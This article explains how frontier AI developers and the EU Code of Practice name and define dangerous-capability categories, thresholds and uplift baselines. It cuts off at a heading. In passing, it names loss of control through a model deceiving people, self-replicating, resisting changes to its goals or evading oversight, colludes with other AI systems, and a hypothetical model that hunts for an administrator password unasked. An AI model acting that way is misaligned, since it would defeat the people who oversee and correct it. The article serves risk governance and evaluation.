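# Shared names and definitions for dangerous AI capabilities and risk domains

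## What is a dangerous-capability category, and why do shared names matter?

A dangerous-capability category is a group of related ways in which an advanced AI model could contribute to severe harm, as classified by AI developers and regulators. One category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and another covers attacks on computer systems. The categories apply to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. For each category, a developer decides what to test before a release and when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. Most of the grouping happens in safety frameworks, the published rules a developer uses to identify severe risks and decide what safeguards they require. There is no single list of categories. Even within one field, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from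 AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), there is "no commonly agreed-upon ontology of AI risk in biology".

Lists of dangerous-capability categories are recent. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed that December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in May 2024, sixteen organisations signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in France. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, issued a preliminary taxonomy of safety tests in 2024 and a survey of its members' frameworks, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), in June 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published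 the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies then began writing frameworks to comply with legislation. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both the Californian law and the EU Code, in May 2026.

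### The basic terms

Harm is damage, such as deaths or a hospital losing its records. A hazard is something that could cause harm, but definitions differ on what counts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm". The OECD also ties the word to events, specifically those that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) adopts the older sense from safety engineering, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm. A model that can write working attack code is a hazard in the engineering sense even while it sits unused on a server. On the event-based definition, the hazard would be its release or use. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.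 The same attack code poses little risk if everyone has patched the software it targets, but a great deal if half the world's hospitals still run the old version.

A capability is something a model can do. Bengio and colleagues tie it to "specific conditions", while *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions. The difference matters in testing because a poor score with clumsy prompts doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, so OpenAI treats one-time test results as a lower bound. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm if nothing prevented it.

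Propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, as distinct from its ability to do so, and an affordance is something that its setting lets it do. If a model is used to tidy a company's file server, its skill at finding the administrator's password is a capability. If it looks for the password unasked in one run out of fifty, that is a propensity. Its live connection to the server is an affordance, which the company could remove without changing the model. The European Commission separates the three, so some items appear twice in its chapter. It lists skill at using tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance, and it lists deception as both an ability and a tendency.

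A threat model describes who could use an AI model to cause harm, and how. For example, a small criminal gang might use a model to write convincing emails to the staff of a water company, obtain a password, and then have the model look for a route from the office network to the pumps. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might help bring it about, or start from what the model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two. The EU Code uses the term "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

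A developer uses threat models to set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger further assessment or safeguards. It writes these thresholds into its safety framework as if-then rules. For instance, if a model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, the developer must have filters for such requests and protections against theft of the model's files in place before release.

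### Four ways of naming a category

CBRN is named after a class of weapons, and so after an outcome. Cyber offence refers to an activity, using a model to carry out or materially assist attacks on computer systems, whatever damage follows. "Autonomy" describes how a model behaves. "Loss of control" describes a failure of oversight in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Each is a reasonable way to name a category, but categories in a list that mixes them will overlap, because a single case can fit several of them.

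OpenAI mixed the principles from the start. The four categories in its 2023 framework were cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. It placed tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access) under persuasion, although many cyberattacks begin that way. Its explanation of the "medium" level for cybersecurity mentions Russian disinformation groups, which one would expect to find under persuasion. A model that copied itself out of the company's servers would count under autonomy, but it would probably have to defeat computer security to do so. The Forum's three consensus domains and the EU Code's four specified risks mix the same principles.

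OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were "not necessarily independent" and said it had grouped some risks for "operational efficiencies", so that specialists in each field could build their own tests and safeguards. That seems a fair defence. A virologist and a penetration tester need different equipment, and a list that follows the division of labour is easier to work with than a logically tidy one. But overlapping categories make it harder to count incidents or to tell which category has become safer, because a case that fits two categories may be counted twice, or not at all if each team assumes the other has recorded it.

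### What "cyber uplift" leaves open

Suppose a developer announces: "The model gives cyber uplift." Uplift is the added ability a person gains from a model, measured against a stated baseline without it. The announcement sounds like a finding, but it leaves five things open:

1. Uplift to whom?
2. For what act?
3. Compared with which tools?
4. With how much harm?
5. With or without safeguards?

Even the word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how four organisations use it. The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it for the help AI gives bad actors with real-world harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for CBRN risks without defining how to measure it. OpenAI, when it has used the word at all, has meant the change in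 performance from one model version to the next. Under OpenAI's usage, the announcement would mean only that the new model does better than the old one on hacking tests.

Conclusions about whether a model adds risk can reverse depending on who uses it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can turn the same information into operational capacity. States gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, though a small gain may matter more in their hands. That analysis concerns biology, but the pattern plausibly applies to other domains. For example, a model that enables a novice to break into computer systems may add nothing to an intelligence agency's abilities. Every test assumes a particular kind of user. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release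 Risk Management* (2026) describes the results of misuse tests as sensitive to who takes part and what resources they get.

The act that "cyber" refers to can range from translating a phishing email to discovering an unknown flaw in a power station's software. OpenAI put help with translation at the bottom of its 2023 scale and fully automated discovery of such flaws at the top. Defining an act precisely takes some work. To make a CBRN threshold testable, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) has to define who counts as a non-expert, which steps between acquiring materials and evading defences the test must cover, and how detailed the model's instructions must be.

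Companies measure uplift against different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic compared its models, before applying safeguards, with a fixed baseline from 2023. Microsoft compared its models with the tools available at the time, including models that anyone can download. Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that no existing tool could, including other frontier models. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical threats compared with the tools of 2021. A new model that finds software flaws only as well as an existing free model gives large uplift over the tools of 2021 but none over those of today.

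Both answers are correct, but each baseline has a drawback. A moving baseline captures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools and models make possible. But it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", where successive models each add a little risk and together add a lot. A fixed baseline prevents this, but a company may struggle to keep to it while less careful competitors move ahead.

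On the amount of harm, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a simple formula. For each type of attack,

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI and without it. Some invented figures: 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $1 million per success give $20 million of expected harm. If a model doubles the attempts and lifts the success rate to 3%, the figure becomes $60 million, so the model has added $40 million. A report that attackers work twice as fast doesn't by itself say which of the three terms has moved, or whether any has.

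Anterola and colleagues also show why this matters for thresholds. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, sets its cyber threshold at added expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, describes what a model can do without stating a baseline. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google's. Anterola and colleagues chose the parameters behind their own cyber estimates for illustration, so their formula is more trustworthy than their totals.

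Safeguards can also change a model's rating. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a version of the model without protections, including copies specially trained for misuse, and on a version with them. It could release the model only if the protected version scored "medium" or lower. The same model could therefore rate "high" without protections and "medium" with them. The form of release matters too, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can remove its protections.

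With the gaps filled, the announcement might read: "With its safeguards off, the model enables people with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software, which they could not do with the public tools of January 2026, and we expect this to add $40 million of damage a year." That is clumsy, but someone could check it. Amazon's cyber threshold, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes three of these details: a "moderately skilled actor", the discovery and exploitation of "new, high-value vulnerabilities", and a baseline of other publicly available research or tools. It does not give an amount of harm or mention safeguards.

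### What shared names are for, and what they cost

The most obvious use of shared names is comparing test results. Two studies might both be called "biological uplift for novices" but test different skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, novices attempted a laboratory procedure with either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone, and the group was too small for a statistically significant result. A March 2026 study described in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* instead used biosecurity knowledge tasks, comparing novices who had access to several frontier models with novices who had only internet search. A government that averaged the two results would learn nothing reliable about either skill, because handling samples is different from answering questions.

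Incident reporting also needs shared names. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic notes in its endorsement of the bill. OpenAI classifies incidents internally by definitions that suit its own operational decisions, then determines which ones it must legally report. If one firm files an AI agent's break-in under cyber offence and another files a near-identical case under loss of control, the state's totals for both categories would be misleading.

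Shared names matter most where one law covers many firms. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework and then requires the developer to follow it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework in how it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Whether or not the allegation is correct, a state can now enforce a company's own wording, so two companies with different wording may owe different duties for equally capable models.

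Vocabularies can also differ within a single firm. Anthropic's framework for legal compliance covers cyber offence, but Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 of its separate voluntary policy, from February 2026, had no cyber threshold. "Systemic risk" may be the term with the least consistent meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from changes in behaviour, organisations and society, including effects on the labour market. In EU law it means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. OpenAI uses it to cover both the EU's meaning and California's "catastrophic risk".

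At Seoul, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government. Agreeing on names is a smaller step than agreeing on thresholds, but it has to come first, because nobody can agree on how much "cyber uplift" is too much while the phrase has four meanings. Firms could still differ under a common threshold, since Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum, with a common way of measuring it, that any company could exceed.

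A fixed list can, however, miss a new hazard. OpenAI called its 2023 list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". The Frontier Model Forum expects domains to be added and amended, and the European Commission has signatories of its Code look beyond the specified risks to others, such as concentration of power and risks to public mental health. These provisions help in principle, but named categories tend to come with a threshold, a set of tests and people assigned to run them, which makes it harder for an unnamed hazard to get attention.

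## What have the frontier developers agreed on through the Frontier Model Forum?

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a non-profit business association under US tax law. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member fees fund it, a board of members' representatives oversees it, and it does not lobby.

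By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted twelve developers that had published a safety framework, and half of them (Cohere, G42, Magic, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI) were not members of the Forum.

The Forum develops its publications through interviews and workshops with safety specialists from its member companies. It adds comments from outside researchers "where possible", according to its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. It publishes short issue briefs and longer technical reports, which describe common practice and recommend some of it but set no binding rules for members.

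### Names for the tests

In December 2024 the Forum published two taxonomies of safety evaluations, because evaluations differed "substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". The general one, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, sorts tests by method and by objective.

It covers three methods. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, usually graded by machine, used to compare models. In red-teaming, testers (mostly human experts) act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. A controlled trial compares people who have access to the model with people who don't.

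There are also three objectives. A maximal capability evaluation tests for the most harmful thing a model can do without safeguards. Testers may retrain the model or give it extra tools, but they should have a particular attacker in mind, such as a thief who has the model's files and little computing power. A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful ability remains with the safeguards on. An uplift study measures how much better people do with the model than without it.

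A test's result is hard to interpret without a label from each list. If a model scores 10% on a benchmark of dangerous biology, it may know very little biology, which fits a maximal capability evaluation, or it may know a lot and have refused to answer, which fits a safeguard evaluation. The two lists are not fully independent, since uplift studies typically use controlled trials.

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy for AI and biology keeps the three methods but replaces the objectives with four "domains":

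- scientific knowledge, meaning general facts and concepts
- scientific reasoning, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph
- hazardous biological knowledge, which follows the making of a weapon through ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification
- automated processes, where the model carries out a step itself instead of explaining it.

"Amplification" includes using a model to run a social engineering campaign alongside a biological attack, so the biology list also covers some manipulation. The word "domain" is awkward too, because elsewhere the Forum uses it for whole areas of risk, such as CBRN.

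An appendix to the biology taxonomy lists 18 public evaluations from 2023 and 2024. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies (some used two methods). So the public evidence at that point was mostly about models' knowledge, and much less about what people could do with the models.

The Forum has not revised either taxonomy. Its *Publications* shows additions, but no second edition of any of its 2024 and 2025 classifications. One addition, from July 2025, classifies safeguards against biological misuse. Another, the Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks, adds two methods to the original three: capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI agent tries to solve hacking puzzles in an isolated environment, and cyber ranges, in which it attacks a simulated network. The report puts most cyber tests in one domain, "cyber operation assistance", and divides it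 into six skills: reconnaissance, social engineering, writing malicious code, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, using tools, and network operations. Some of these are stages of an attack, but others, like using tools, could come up at any stage, so testers can't read the list as a sequence as they can the biology list.

### Who may see the results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts the contents of an evaluation report into three tiers, because a detailed account of a biology test helps other researchers check the test but may also help someone build a weapon.

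The public tier covers the research question, general method, participants' expertise, models tested, headline findings and limitations. Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results are shared with trusted networks, which include government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers. The private tier covers specific model weaknesses, training data and private datasets. A developer might share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

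Eight of the 18 kinds of information can change tier depending on what the test finds. For example, naming the model is normally good practice, but not if the test has found an exploitable weakness that would significantly raise biological risk. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, but there was too little consensus to put this in the public tier. Some also argued for more openness in general whenever a developer claims that its model *cannot* do something. That seems right to me as a principle of evidence, because less needs to be kept secret and outsiders have more reason to check the claim, though it is a little optimistic about developers.

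The tiers make it harder to build a shared vocabulary, because a claim of "uplift" leaves out details that are in the threat model. Under the Forum's scheme, the public may learn who took part in a test and how well they did, but the full description of what the test was meant to represent stays within the trusted network.

### From a test to a conclusion

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) describes three ways a developer can argue from test results to a judgement about risk.

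A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the older model was safe enough to release without safeguards and the new one scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that the new one is safe enough too. This method takes few resources, but it depends on benchmarks that still distinguish strong models from weak ones. A model can also improve in one dangerous specialty while its general scores barely change.

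A bottleneck assessment starts by identifying what stops attackers now. Suppose experts think that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills. The developer then tests whether the model can help novices complete laboratory procedures. If it can't, the obstacle remains, and the developer can conclude that the risk is low, provided the experts picked the right obstacle.

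A threat simulation assessment does not rely on that assumption. Novices attempt a safe imitation of a long part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success rates. This is the most direct of the three assessments and takes the most work. The Forum describes a sequence in which a developer moves to a more demanding assessment only when a simpler one is inconclusive, but it acknowledges that real assessments often run in parallel and that bottleneck tests and threat simulations are not sharply distinct.

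Even a good simulation doesn't measure risk. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has since convened a working group with Concordia AI that distinguishes what a test examines from what its findings can establish. A test may examine a bare model, a configured system, a set of safeguards or people's performance with AI. The group writes, "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." For example, a trial might show that novices succeed twice as often with a model, but not how many people would try.

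### Which risks belong in a framework

The June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds deals with the risks themselves. In it, the Frontier Model Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework:

1. Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger and is not merely as useful as existing tools, such as search engines.
2. Severity and scale: the result could be severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
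3. Credibility: there is a believable path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
4. Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be instantaneous or impossible to undo, with little warning.

One risk in the Forum's CBRN domain is that a novice uses a model to make a biological weapon. Its severity is easy to establish, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads. The risk is reasonably credible because biological weapons have long existed, although evidence about novices is limited. The marginal risk depends on the model. One that can work out why an experiment failed might help a novice much more than a search engine would, whereas one that recites textbooks adds almost nothing.

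Mass unemployment caused by AI is outside the Forum's domains, but someone could make a decent case for including it under the four tests as written. A model that does office work cheaply adds something that older tools did not. The damage could reach tens of billions of dollars, and many economists would call the path credible. Velocity seems to be the only obstacle, because jobs would disappear over months or years and governments would see it happening. But the Forum's wording is "instantaneous *or* potentially irreversible", and a lost career can be hard to recover.

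The tests also don't easily explain why the Forum includes one of its risks. It finds emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last covers systems that act against human intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. The Forum calls these risks "entirely novel" and says they lack established assessment frameworks, which makes their credibility harder to judge than that of a chemical attack. They may well belong on the list, but the tests look to me more like a rationale for a list developers already had than a procedure that produced it. By then Anthropic's first framework was 21 months old and OpenAI's was 18 months old.

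Each member's framework covered "two or more" of the three domains, which could reflect much less agreement than the phrase "domains of consensus" suggests. In a hypothetical case where two companies covered CBRN and cyber, two covered CBRN and autonomy, and two covered cyber and autonomy, each domain would appear in only four of the six frameworks. Agreement on cyber was firmer by February 2026, when the Forum reported that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

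Autonomy remains the least settled of the three, even in name. In its April 2025 report, the Forum used both "advanced autonomous behavior" and "autonomous AI research and development". The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* uses "model autonomy". These terms don't mean quite the same thing, since a company could automate AI research with a system that never disobeyed anyone.

### Two thresholds

A developer that includes a risk has to set a threshold for how much of it is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already sorted thresholds by what they measure: the computing power used in training, the probability and size of a harm, a model's capabilities, or its contribution to a specified outcome. Capability thresholds were the most common, mainly because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better indicator of danger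 than computing power.

In June the Frontier Model Forum classified thresholds by the stage of a decision at which they apply. An *enabling capability threshold* marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Google calls these "Critical Capability Levels", and several other members call them "Capability Thresholds". Once a model has crossed an enabling threshold, the developer uses an *acceptable training or deployment threshold* to decide whether the safeguards make it acceptable to release the model or continue training it.

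A model that can guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon has crossed the enabling threshold, but the company may still sell it if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A headline that a model has "crossed a threshold" could therefore refer to a warning the company has dealt with or a limit that should keep the model off the market.

The acceptable threshold is the vaguer of the two. In mid-2025 OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" harm. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have decades of data on how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable data, so their most consequential decision depends on words like "sufficiently" and "appropriately".

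### Two baselines, and how risk creeps

Every threshold also needs a baseline to measure risk against. The Forum calls a fixed baseline "static historical" and a moving one "marginal". A marginal baseline allows risk creep. Suppose each new model may add up to 5% to the risk that already exists when it is released. Ten models in a row could each add 4% and stay within the limit, while total risk rises by almost half.

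Suppose novices using 2023 tools succeed in 5% of attempts at a simulated attack, and companies consider an increase of 10 percentage points unacceptable. Four companies then release models without effective safeguards, each model slightly better than the last.

| Tools available | Novices' success rate | Points added to what was already available | Points added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 | 5% | n/a | n/a |
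| Model A | 9% | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 13% | 4 | 8 |
| Model C | 17% | 4 | 12 |
| Model D | 21% | 4 | 16 |

On the marginal baseline all four models pass, because none adds more than four points. On the static baseline, models C and D fail. If $p_0$ is the success rate in 2023 and $p_i$ the rate after release $i$, then

$$p_n - p_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Limiting how much each release can add does not limit the total unless the number of releases is also limited. In the example, novices end up succeeding four times as often as before, even though nobody has broken a rule.

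The static baseline also has a problem. If anyone can download model D and a fifth company builds a model that takes novices to 17%, releasing the new model would make no attacker more capable, yet the static rule would forbid it. Companies in that position will be tempted to abandon the rule. The marginal baseline has a worse problem, which the Forum also notes, because one irresponsible developer can shift it for everyone. If that developer released a model at 30%, careful companies could release models the next day that they would previously have held back.

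In practice, members mixed the approaches. Anthropic measured capabilities against a 2023 baseline, but its mid-2025 framework let it reconsider its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI allowed itself a similar adjustment if it announced the change, confirmed that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise, and kept its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. Newer work continues the mixture. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's scale for rating ways around cyber safeguards gives a zero for capability gain to anything no better than existing tools, so a zero may represent a different level of capability in 2028 than in 2026.

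The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem's and share enough about their safeguards for others to check them. This would discourage undercutting, but I doubt it would stop creep, because a whole industry can keep to a common standard that is too low.

Risk can also accumulate across attackers. In its 2026 cyber report, the Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh a model that slightly helps many novices against one that helps a single attacker do enormous damage. None of the success rates in the table would measure the total risk from novices, which depends on the number of attempts.

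### What a description is worth

The obvious criticism of the Forum is that it describes its member companies' practices as emerging consensus, when those companies fund and oversee it and their specialists supply much of its material. A survey of members' practices is also likely to miss anything that none of them does. The 2026 cyber report is better than this criticism would predict, because it identifies a gap that the frameworks share. They concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

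A more serious problem is that the Forum's agreements are not binding. Members share a vocabulary, but the Forum has no power over whether they set limits or where they set them. In the same month that the Forum reported agreement on cyber, Anthropic issued a version of its voluntary policy that, as Anterola and colleagues noted, had no cyber threshold, although the company's legal-compliance framework covered cyber offence.

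The best reply is that the people who run the tests will use these terms. A regulator could write a neater taxonomy that testing teams never used. The Forum's members, by contrast, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers "capabilities of concern". The Forum's examples of these are CBRN threats, offensive cyber and model autonomy, which are close to the three domains of the June report. If a company copies the Forum's wording into a framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, California can also hold the company to that wording.

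I think the reply succeeds for the names of methods and domains, but mostly fails for measurements. The 2026 cyber report lists nine benchmarks that members cite. Seven are cited by only one company each, and none by more than three. Members likewise set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum says it may be useful to agree on what "significant" means.

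## What does the EU Code of Practice list as systemic risks, and how was the list drawn up?

The European Union's list of systemic risks is backed by law, unlike the Frontier Model Forum's domains, which are not binding. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model's developer to the firms that build products on it.

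The definition names no particular hazard, but Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, discrimination and invasions of privacy. The Act left it to a code of practice to turn such examples into a taxonomy.

That taxonomy is Appendix 1 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The appendix covers types of risk, the characteristics that make a risk systemic, sources of risk, and four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

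### What signing commits a company to

Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, that it complies with Article 55 in some other way. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which it keeps up to date, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

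Most of the 21 probably have little to do under the safety chapter, because it applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would affect only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years.

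For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and keeps monitoring after release. It sets criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and may continue to develop or sell the model only if the risk meets those criteria. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasoning and results, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

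The Code treats the four specified risks more strictly than others. A company has to assess them even if it thinks they have nothing to do with its model. It also has to define "systemic risk tiers" for them, which are measurable levels based on what the model can do, much like the capability thresholds in safety frameworks. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. For any other risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. Each company decides where its tiers begin, so two signatories can assess the same specified risk against quite different limits.

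### The four specified risks

The CBRN entry covers attacks and accidents that a model helps cause. A model can do this by making it much easier for malicious actors to get started, or by greatly increasing the damage they can do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

The entry on loss of control uses the phrase in its usual sense. It lists several possible origins, including a model's misalignment with human intentions, self-replication, deception, resistance to having its goals changed, and autonomous creation or improvement of other AI systems.

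Cyber offence means large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure. As with CBRN, a model can contribute by lowering the barriers to entry or increasing the impact of attacks. The examples include finding software flaws automatically, writing code to exploit them, and scaling up attacks.

Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition covers only manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The drafters were particularly concerned about long conversations with a model and about influence that people can't reasonably detect.

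Three of the five questions that "cyber uplift" leaves open get different answers for each risk:

| | Who gains the ability? | For what act? | How much harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | "Malicious actors" of any skill; nobody in the case of accidents | Any step from design to use | No amount |
| Loss of control | No human user; the model itself acts | Escaping direction, modification or shutdown | No amount, and no description of what follows the loss |
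| Cyber offence | "Malicious actors" of any skill | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | "Large-scale", without a figure |
| Harmful manipulation | Anyone; the wording limits only the targets | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour | Large populations or high-stakes decisions, without a figure |

The other two questions have the same answers for every definition. None of the definitions gives a baseline, although "lowering the barriers" implies a comparison. The nearest thing to a baseline is in Appendix 2, which lets a signatory use an earlier model, including one released before the Code, as a "safe reference model" if it qualifies. If a new model is similarly safe or safer, the signatory has lighter duties and, for example, doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. This compares two models, though, rather than attackers with and without a model.

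The Code deals with safeguards much better. A Model Report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

The gaps leave much of the interpretation to the company. Suppose a model lets a mediocre criminal extort money from ten small firms a week instead of two. This could count as "large-scale" if the term refers to the number of victims, but not if it refers to the size of each attack. The company would also have to decide whether automating a well-known trick makes it "sophisticated".

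### Autonomy and AI research are sources of risk

Several developers treat autonomy as a separate risk domain. The Code instead lists "capabilities to operate autonomously" and "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among 14 capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk. The list also includes long-term planning, evading human oversight, self-replication and controlling physical systems.

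Another list contains ten propensities, including misalignment, "hallucination", discriminatory bias, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have. A further 13 items cover affordances and circumstances, such as the model's access to tools, its number of users, how easily someone could steal it or remove its protections, and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Autonomy appears here again, as the degree of human oversight, which is reasonable because a company can make a very capable agent less autonomous by requiring a person to approve each action.

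The difference between a source and a specified risk matters in practice because a company doesn't have to set a tier for a source. Suppose a model does half the work of a company's AI researchers and obeys every instruction. The company has to consider this research ability when it analyses loss of control. If it concludes that people can still direct the model and shut it down, it doesn't have to do anything more about the ability under that heading. It might still find that faster research poses a different systemic risk, but it would have to identify that risk itself. Under a safety framework with a threshold for AI research, the same model might require new safeguards before anyone could use it.

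### How a company looks for further risks

The Code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond those it lists. For example, a model might write much of the control software for Europe's electricity networks and make the same subtle mistake for a dozen operators. If that mistake disconnected all their networks at once, the blackout would fall outside cyber offence because it would not involve an attack.

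The company should have started by listing possible risks from the five types in the appendix: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It has to consider past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office. The appendix also gives examples for signatories to draw on, including risks to critical infrastructure, so the list should include the risk of a blackout.

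Next, the company examines the risk's characteristics, three of which are essential and come from the legal definition. A blackout would plainly affect the EU market, and the mistake could spread along the value chain through every firm that uses the code. It is harder to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It seems to be, because no operator would have trusted a weaker model with the software, so the operators became exposed only when the model was good enough to rely on. This seems more convincing than the counterargument the company could make, that a weaker model would make more mistakes and so the danger shrinks as models improve.

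Six more characteristics contribute to the judgement. A risk looks more systemic if it

- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with the model's reach
- materialises quickly
- sets off other risks or chain reactions
- is hard to reverse
- lets a few people or events cause disproportionate damage.

The blackout fits most of these. It takes seconds, starts from one mistake, and spreads to trains, hospitals and water pumps. It is less clearly irreversible, since the power would probably be back within days. The appendix doesn't specify how many of the six have to apply. The company also looks at the sources of the risk, which here include unreliable performance, the number of business users and access to critical infrastructure.

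If the company decides that the risk is systemic, it has to test for it and set acceptance criteria, as it does for the specified risks. If not, it only has to describe in the Model Report how it reached its list. The AI Office can read the report, but the company makes the first decision, and it would save time and money by deciding that the risk is not systemic.

### Why the Code says "risk modelling"

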